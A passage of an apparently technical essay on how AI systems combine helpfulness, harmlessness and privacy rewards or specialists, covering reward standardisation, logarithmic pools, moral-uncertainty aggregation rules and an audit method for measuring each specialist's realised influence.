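Under GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.1% for communication quality but only 12.3% for completeness, an imbalance one would expect if high scores on easy criteria were making up for low scores on hard ones. RVPO's main advantage is that its models deteriorated less late in training. At the best point in training, using a single overall score worked nearly as well as RVPO for the largest model, perhaps because a judge that assesses the whole answer can give it a low score for a serious omission even if the style is good. The researchers chose k using the 7-billion-parameter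 model's results on the same benchmark, so the other two model sizes are fairer tests.

The soft minimum also has hidden weights, because it gives the most influence to whichever reward scores an answer lowest. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's scores with random ones, that criterion's influence rose to 1.19 times an equal share under the soft minimum and 2.10 times under a strict minimum. A harmlessness scorer that failed answers at random would therefore gain influence because of its errors.

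### Noise, units and stakes

The spread of a reward model's scores is like a specialist's confidence. Developers often train reward models on pairs of replies, so the difference between two scores estimates the log-odds that people prefer one reply to the other. A model that predicts these preferences more confidently therefore gives more widely spread scores. Doubling all the scores doubles the reward's effective weight, as it did for separately tuned specialists.

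But the spread of the scores also depends on the answers being scored. If a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the answers are correct and about 0.22 when 95% are, even though its confidence in each score is the same. A reward's influence can therefore change during training while the reward model and its stated weight stay the same. If the reward isn't a prediction, we can't use calibration to tell whether its scores are too widely spread.

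Standardising is the right correction when a wide spread of scores only reflects units, as when one scorer marks out of 100 and another out of 10, but it does harm when a narrow spread is mostly noise. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and two rewards. The model has almost mastered the first reward, and the remaining differences of 0.05 are random. Standardising turns them into 1.41, compared with 1.73 for a real difference on the second reward, and the noise changes which answer ranks first. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a general version of the problem, in which the noise in training updates grows as a prompt's reward variance shrinks.

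Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, therefore take the opposite approach to MO-GRPO and treat a wide spread as a sign of useful information. They standardise each reward and then weight it by

wᵢσᵢ ÷ (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ)

Ordinary GRPO already applies these weights implicitly. For each prompt, the rule ranks the answers as the plain weighted sum does, and differs only in making smaller updates when the rewards conflict. On mathematics with a length limit, it brought Qwen3-8B-Base to an average accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 46.3% for the plain sum. GDPO reached only 14.7%, and almost all of its answers were within the limit. Standardising each reward separately can't fully explain GDPO's low accuracy, because a version without its final standardisation across the batch reached 45.4%.

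Another option is to reduce the weight of a reward that the model has nearly mastered. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each weight by a power of the reward's remaining room for improvement. This gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics. It could be risky when the rewards represent values. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and an average reward of 0.5 out of 1, while harmlessness has a weight of 0.3 and an average reward of 0.95. With a power of 1, the weights become 0.35 and 0.015, so harmlessness keeps only 4% of the total. Its weight would recover only after the model had started to become more dangerous. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their method forces the model to preserve what it has learned.

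Spread can also reflect how much the choice between replies matters. Suppose four replies to the question about poisonous gas score 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 for harmlessness, and four birthday poems score 0.97, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.99. Standardising within each prompt turns both sets into −1, −1, 1 and 1. A trivial difference between poems then counts as much as the difference between instructions for making poison and a safe reply.

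Equalising the spread does not distinguish between noise, units and stakes. Fixing each reward's scale in advance, as a designer can do for a panel of judges, at least separates units from stakes. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) takes the scale from a frozen reference set. With a fixed standard deviation of 0.2, the replies about gas would lie 2 standard deviations from their group's mean and the poems only 0.05. Ichihara and colleagues found that a fixed scale also prevented the model from sacrificing accuracy for readability, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. They warn that the spread differs between types of text, so a scale from one set of prompts may not suit another.

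The choice of reference set then affects the balance between values, even if the stated weights stay the same. If the set contains few dangerous requests, harmlessness scores will hardly vary, and dividing by their small standard deviation will make harmlessness count for more in training. A set full of dangerous requests would have the opposite effect.

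## When confidence should count, and how to measure its influence

In each of the eight cases, a component's influence depends partly on something other than the stated weights. The cases differ in whether anyone can check that factor against a right answer, and in what a designer would have to do to make influence match the stated weights.

| Case | Combination rule | What acts as confidence | Right answer to calibrate against? | What restores the stated weights |
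|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text encoders | Product of bell curves | Precision | Yes, such as the digit shown | Dividing each weight by the encoder's precision for that input |
| Standard and robust classifier | Average of calibrated probabilities | Probability of the top label | Yes, the label | Nothing to restore: confidence is meant to decide |
| Language models combined at each word | Logarithmic pool | Sharpness, set by the training penalty and the reward's scale | Not for the balance between values | Multiplying each weight by that specialist's penalty, if the rewards share an agreed scale |
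| Five moral specialists | Average of scores or ranks, sometimes weighted by diversity | Spread and shape of the scores | Only for which value a claim involves | No weights stated; plain average rank gives equal ones |
| Moral ratings | Votes weighted by estimated reliability | Gap between a model's typical high and low ratings, relative to their scatter | Public opinion, if someone surveys it | No weights stated; survey answers could correct the estimates |
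| Judges who state confidence | Priority times confidence | The stated number | Yes for factual questions | Leaving confidence out, although the first judge then always wins |
| Judges whose scores are averaged | Mean | Spread of the scores | Human ratings, within one value | Standardising on a fixed set of prompts, after combining the judges for each value |
| Reward models in training | Weighted sum, standardised within a group | Spread among answers to the same prompt | Yes for mathematics, not for the balance between values | Standardising before weighting; an easy reward may also need a condition |

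When a question has a right answer, a model's confidence can justify giving the model more influence, as it does for calibrated classifiers and in votes weighted by log-odds. No row has a right answer for how to balance two values. Whether confidence should count there depends on what that confidence is about.

### Four things a sharp output can mean

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish an online review of a bad builder, and the draft includes the builder's address. A helpfulness specialist leans towards keeping it, because the address would help neighbours recognise the firm. A privacy specialist with a stated weight of 0.3 gives "remove it" a probability of 0.95.

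That number could reflect certainty about a fact that someone can look up, namely that the address is a private home and not an office. If 95% of the addresses that get a 0.95 turn out to be homes, the confidence is justified and should count.

Confidence could instead reflect how bad publication would be. If the builder has moved to escape a violent ex-partner, the objection is far stronger than if he dislikes junk mail, and most designers would want it to weigh more. To decide how much more, they would need a scale of harm, which a probability doesn't provide.

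The 0.95 might also come from instructions that call privacy a fundamental right. It would then reflect certainty that privacy matters, which the designer already took into account when choosing 0.3, and counting it again would overrule that choice. Or the specialist may be more confident only because it was trained longer than the other one. That extra confidence means nothing, and a higher temperature should remove it.

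A specialist can be less confident in the case where more is at stake. Suppose it is 95% sure that one builder's address is a home, and publishing the address would do 1 unit of harm on the designer's scale if so. It is only 20% sure that a second builder is in hiding, but publishing that builder's address would do 50 units of harm if so. The expected harms are 0.95 and 10, so the second case calls for much more caution. If the specialist reported probability and severity separately, the system could multiply them.

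A single probability can't be split up afterwards. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, model the chance that someone prefers one reply to another as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)/q))

where r₁ and r₂ are the replies' true worth and q is the amount of noise in the judgment. A gap of 2.94 with noise of 1 gives 0.95, and so does a gap of 0.294 with noise of 0.1. Only the ratio shows up in people's choices. Khorasani and colleagues therefore also use annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred a reply. Even then, they prove, one comparison per prompt isn't enough to separate noise from strength, and most of their training prompts have only one. They estimate the noise by pooling information across prompts, and warn that the result may also absorb errors with no clear interpretation.

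### Whether confidence should move the trade-off

The case against letting confidence affect a trade-off between values can be put as a short argument:

1. The stated weights already say how much each value counts.
2. Confidence about a value can't be checked against outcomes.
3. So any influence that a specialist gains from confidence is unauthorised.

The problem with the opening premise is that a weight of 0.3 measures how much privacy counts in general, but not how much privacy is at stake in a given conversation. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe someone with 51% credence, or degree of belief, in a moral theory on which a choice is a minor matter, and 49% in a theory on which one of the options is gravely wrong. They think it would be reckless to follow the more probable theory and ignore the difference in stakes.

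A value's weight may also need to depend on how well its specialist can judge the facts. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. It can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many diabetics may need. Counting lives favours the insulin only if the blockade lasts, and the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict that well. They propose reducing the weight of the utilitarian assessment of saving the insulin, by a factor of ten in their example.

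When a theory's weight differs between options, the system can pick an option that every theory considers worse. Suppose two equally weighted theories rate option A at 10 and 2, and option B at 9 and 1. If the context reduces the first theory's weight to 0.1 for A only, A scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and B scores 5, so the system picks B even though both theories prefer A. Szabo and Modgil see this as a variant of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily a fault. A designer who does consider it a fault can keep the weights the same for every option and have each specialist report an expected value that already allows for its uncertainty. The system then can't choose an option that every specialist rates lower.

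Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, objects to fixing weights in advance for a different reason. Thinking more about a dilemma can change how one understands the situation, and the original weights may not suit the new understanding. That seems right, but it supports revising the weights for a reason, not letting them vary with a specialist's confidence.

Confidence about a value can be checked against people's choices. If a specialist gives "remove the address" a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of a chosen group would remove it, the specialist is calibrated to that group. Developers already do something similar in matters of taste. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) had seven annotators make 2,696 comparisons between clips from six video generators, then fitted the weights of a combined quality score, with up to 16 dimensions, to their preferences.

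The annotators agreed with one another 66.9% of the time on average. If that is the chance that two of them make the same choice, and every comparison divides them in the same proportion, then about 79% take the majority side (0.79² + 0.21² is about 0.67). A specialist calibrated to this group would give the majority choice a probability of 0.79 each time. A confidence of 0.95 would be demonstrably too high, even though the question is a matter of taste.

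This tests a forecast of the group's opinion. If the group judges only privacy, the specialist's confidence shows how much people agree about privacy, not how much privacy should count. If the group judges whole replies, its verdicts replace the stated weights, as the panel's verdicts did for the fitted exponents. So the premise holds for certainty that a value matters, but not for facts or for forecasts of what people would choose.

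A designer can authorise the influence that comes from confidence. Someone who combines rewards in a logarithmic pool, knowing that larger differences in reward will count for more, has chosen to let stakes count. That choice is sensible if the rewards share a scale on which a larger difference means a more serious matter. A designer who set weights of 0.7 and 0.3 without knowing that a longer training run would change their effect has not made that choice.

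The argument is therefore a reason to discount training artefacts and a specialist's certainty that its own value matters, but not well-founded confidence about facts or stakes measured on a scale the designer has approved.

### Theories with enormous stakes

Philosophers have met the problem of stakes in the study of moral uncertainty, which asks how to act when one isn't sure which moral theory is right. The best-known proposal is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. Each theory gives an option a number for how strong the reasons for choosing it are. One multiplies that number by one's credence in the theory, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total:

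expected choiceworthiness of a = c₁v₁(a) + … + cₙvₙ(a)

When theories share a unit, MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by analogy with ordinary risk. They see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about rain, where people weigh the probability of rain against how much they would mind getting wet.

The rule lets an improbable theory determine a decision if the theory assigns it enormous stakes. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of another firefighting robot, which has time to enter only one room. A collapsed person is behind the right-hand door. Four people may be behind the left-hand door, with a 50% chance that they are at home.

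| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | **−11.98** |

The robot goes right, even though it has 99% credence in utilitarianism, which favors going left. With these numbers, it would go left only if that credence exceeded about 99.99%. Szabo and colleagues prove that, for any existing set of theories and options, a new theory with arbitrarily small credence can determine the ranking if its stakes are large enough.

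They offer two replacements. A *trimmed mean* discards the most extreme ratings at each end, up to a chosen share of the credence. A share of 10% excludes deontology, so the robot goes left. The *weighted median* prevents any minority from taking over, however high its stakes. But a theory with more than half the credence then always determines the result, even if another theory with 49% predicts a catastrophe. With stated weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the median would always match the helpfulness specialist's rating.

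MacAskill and colleagues don't think that takeover is a reason to shrink a theory's stakes. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded that the end of the world must be less bad than it seemed. MacAskill and colleagues accept that tiny probabilities of huge outcomes are a serious problem, but they consider it a problem for decision theory as a whole.

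The rule breaks down when the stakes are infinite. In one of their examples, a man called Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost sure that he should, but has a 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he also has some credence in a theory on which failing to save the lives is infinitely wrong, both options score minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. A logarithmic pool can fail in the same way. If the harmlessness specialist gives "answer" a probability of exactly zero and the helpfulness specialist gives "refuse" zero, both products are zero and there is no pooled distribution.

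The analogy with value specialists is imperfect, because a designer who gives harmlessness a weight of 0.3 is saying how important it is, not that there is a 30% chance that harm matters. Yaacov argues more generally that conflict between values is part of morality itself and doesn't come from ignorance about which theory is true. But the formula is the same, with importance in place of credence, and it still requires a common unit.

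### An equal say for each theory

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a unit in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They rescale every theory's ratings to the same variance, then maximise expected choiceworthiness. They want theories with equal credence to have an "equal say".

One argument for equalising variance is that a theory can't affect any decision if it rates all options the same, so its influence can be measured by how far its ratings are from the nearest uniform set. With the ordinary measure of distance, this is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings. A second argument adapts the idea of voting power. It requires that a small increase in credence in any theory improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory's own standard. Equalising variance is the only consistent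 way to achieve this.

They reject the simpler method of giving every theory the same highest and lowest rating, because it favours theories that sort everything into two extremes. If one theory rates half of ten options at 0 and half at 1, its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. If another rates one option at 0, one at 1 and eight at 0.5, its standard deviation is 0.22. Both theories have the same range, but the first has more than twice the spread. Value specialists whose scores run from 0 to 1 can differ in the same way.

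The result depends heavily on which options the variance covers. If the system standardises within each decision and there are only two options, each theory's ratings become 1 and −1, whatever the stakes, and the weighted sum is a weighted vote. In the cleaning-products example, helpfulness would win every disagreement by 0.7 to 0.3. Standardising within each decision can also make the system's preferences cyclic. If three equally weighted theories rank three replies A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A when it compares them two at a time.

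Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to calculate the variance across all the decisions someone might face, so that some decisions can matter much more than others under a given theory. They admit that this is harder to apply, because it requires knowing how good a vast range of options would be under that theory. For an AI system, a fixed reference set of prompts, like the one used for reward standardisation, is a workable approximation.

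Even this version erases real differences in stakes between theories. Two of its three authors make that case themselves, in the book with Bykvist. They compare a theory that values only humans with one that values all sentient creatures, and three possible worlds:

| World | Humans only | All sentient creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

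The natural reading is that the theories agree about humans and that one of them also values animals. Equalising the variance shrinks the second column by a factor of about 4.6, so 100 humans are worth only about 22 on the theory that includes animals. Under this method, someone who came to care about animals would have to care less about people. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that equal variance can't be how theories really compare, and they use it only for theories that have no other basis for comparison.

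I expect most designers of value specialists to be in that position at first, since helpfulness and harmlessness scores rarely share a unit.

 

Equal variance is a reasonable default for them. If the designer believes the harms in question are more serious than the benefits, the stated weight has to reflect that, because equalizing the variance removes this difference from the scores.

The method also needs ratings that show how much better one option is than another, and some moral views may only rank the options. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* doubts that a plausible theory could provide only a ranking. Its example has three options: donating $5,000 to charity, donating $4,999, and bombing a school. A ranking puts them in the right order but can't show that the last is far worse than the other two.

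### The incentive to exaggerate

If intensity brings influence, whoever controls a specialist has a reason to overstate the specialist's intensity, even if the specialist has no motives of its own. A company might have one team for each value and judge each team by how often the system follows its specialist. A team whose retrained specialist gave sharper scores would then look more successful.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) reports that a group can benefit by misreporting its preferences, and offers a mechanism that makes honest reporting the better choice. It studies this with reward models for harmlessness and humour, which represent two groups with sizes in the ratio 3 to 7, 5 to 5 or 7 to 3. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (2023) combines several parties' probabilities for the next word and treats the incentive to misreport as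 its main challenge. Its setting includes payments, which a company could hardly use between a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model.

Equalising the variance stops a team from gaining influence by doubling every score, but the team can still shift intensity to the prompts where it has the most effect. Suppose a specialist's honest scores are 1 or −1 on every prompt, and the other specialists contest only a tenth of the prompts. If the team reports about 3.2 or −3.2 on the contested tenth and 0 on the rest, the variance is still 1, but the specialist has more than three times its honest influence on the contested prompts. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, states that any normalisation that never chooses an outcome every theory could improve on is open to lying, unless one theory always decides the outcome.

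A designer can make such changes easier to spot by having someone outside the team set the scale, using prompts the team hasn't seen.

### A logarithmic pool as an agreement

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* examines when agents with different values would all benefit from pooling their probability distributions. It defines an outcome's utility to an agent as the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to that outcome. An agent benefits if its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own.

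Suppose the chatbot can answer the question about the cleaners in full, warn about what not to mix, or refuse. The helpfulness specialist assigns these replies probabilities of 0.19, 0.80 and 0.01, and the harmlessness specialist assigns 0.01, 0.80 and 0.19. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool assigns about 0.90 to the warning and 0.05 to each of the other replies. Each specialist's average utility rises from −0.54 under its own distribution to −0.51 under the logarithmic pool, because the pool concentrates on the reply that has the highest probability under both specialists. Under the linear pool, each specialist's average utility is only −0.81.

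The paper proves that a linear pool can never make some agents better off without making others worse off, and that a logarithmic pool can do so only with three or more outcomes. In the original choice between answering and refusing, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, average utility falls from −0.67 to −0.77 for the helpfulness specialist and from −0.20 to −1.09 for the harmlessness specialist. This is a good reason to add a compromise as a third outcome.

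The account is weaker as a justification for giving confident specialists more influence. It defines utility by log-probability, so halving a specialist's temperature doubles every difference in its utility. It also treats a sharp output as a strong preference, whichever of the four meanings the sharpness has. Even the agreement between specialists can depend on temperature. If both specialists in the three-reply example have a temperature of 2, their rankings stay the same, but each one's average utility now falls from −0.84 to −0.93, so the bargain disappears. A bargain that depends on temperature in this way is weak evidence of what the two values have in common.

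### An audit of realised influence

A designer can use three tests to find out what a system is doing without first settling these questions. All three use the original cleaning-products example.

This example varies only the temperature of the harmlessness specialist. The weights stay at 0.7 and 0.3, and the helpfulness specialist stays at 0.6 for "answer".

| Temperature | Its probability for "refuse" | "Answer" in the logarithmic pool | "Answer" in the linear pool |
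|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 0.185 | 0.421 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.354 | 0.435 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.461 | 0.476 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

Both pools switch from refusing to answering at a temperature of about 3. On a real system, the auditor would run a few hundred prompts and report the share of decisions that change. For judges or reward models, the auditor can stretch the scores around their average instead. A weighted vote would not change at any temperature, but the harmlessness specialist has no power in that vote, so passing this test doesn't prove the weights are right.

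Further changes can help trace where the sharpness comes from. In the review example, the auditor could replace the home address with an office address, add that the builder is in hiding, give the specialist more emphatic instructions, or retrain the specialist with a different random seed. The output should change in response to the new facts and the higher stakes. If the wording or the seed changes it just as much, much of the specialist's confidence is unwarranted.

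**Removing each specialist.** Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories dominant if it alone gives the same ranking as the full set, while the remaining theories alone give a different one. The system answers when the harmlessness specialist is removed and refuses when the helpfulness specialist is removed. The full system refuses under both pools, so harmlessness is dominant with 30% of the stated weight. Under the weighted vote the full system answers, so helpfulness is dominant.

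One such case isn't alarming, since a specialist with a small weight may reasonably break a tie. The auditor should count how often each specialist is dominant across many disagreements, and should also remove specialists in groups. Suppose two identical harmlessness specialists each have a weight of 0.15 in the logarithmic pool. If the auditor removes either one and rescales the other weights, the system still refuses, so each seems to have no influence, but removing both makes the system answer.

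The most informative test estimates the system's exchange rate, meaning how much extra usefulness offsets a given increase in danger. It needs ratings that don't come from the specialists. Suppose people rate how useful and how dangerous an answer to each of a set of prompts would be, from 0 to 10, and the designer intends the weights of 0.7 for usefulness and 0.3 for danger to apply to those ratings. Then 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43, extra points of usefulness should offset one extra point of danger.

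Say that the helpfulness specialist's log-odds for "answer" rise by 0.2 for each point of usefulness, while the harmlessness specialist's fall by 1 for each point of danger. If the raters give the question about cleaners 2 for usefulness and 3 for danger, the specialists' log-odds are 0.4 and −3, which correspond to the familiar 0.6 for "answer" and 0.95 for "refuse". In the logarithmic pool, the actual exchange rate is

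(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2) = about 2.1

points of usefulness for each point of danger, five times what the designer intended. The intended trade-off would answer the question, since 0.7 × 2 is more than 0.3 × 3. The system refuses, and at that level of danger it would go on refusing until the usefulness reached about 6.4 instead of 1.3.

An auditor who can't see inside the system can use its decisions alone to estimate the rate at which it trades usefulness against danger. The auditor fits a logistic regression of "answer" or "refuse" on the usefulness and danger ratings, then divides one coefficient by the other. The prompts have to include useful and useless requests at every level of danger. If the dangerous requests are nearly always useless, the regression can't separate the two effects.

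The designer could restore the intended rate by giving the harmlessness specialist a temperature of 5, or by keeping its temperature and changing the weights to about 0.92 and 0.08. Both corrections assume that a point of danger has the same effect everywhere on the scale. A designer may want the system to accept a little danger for a useful answer but refuse a request rated 9 for danger, however useful the answer, so the auditor should estimate the rate separately for mild and severe cases.
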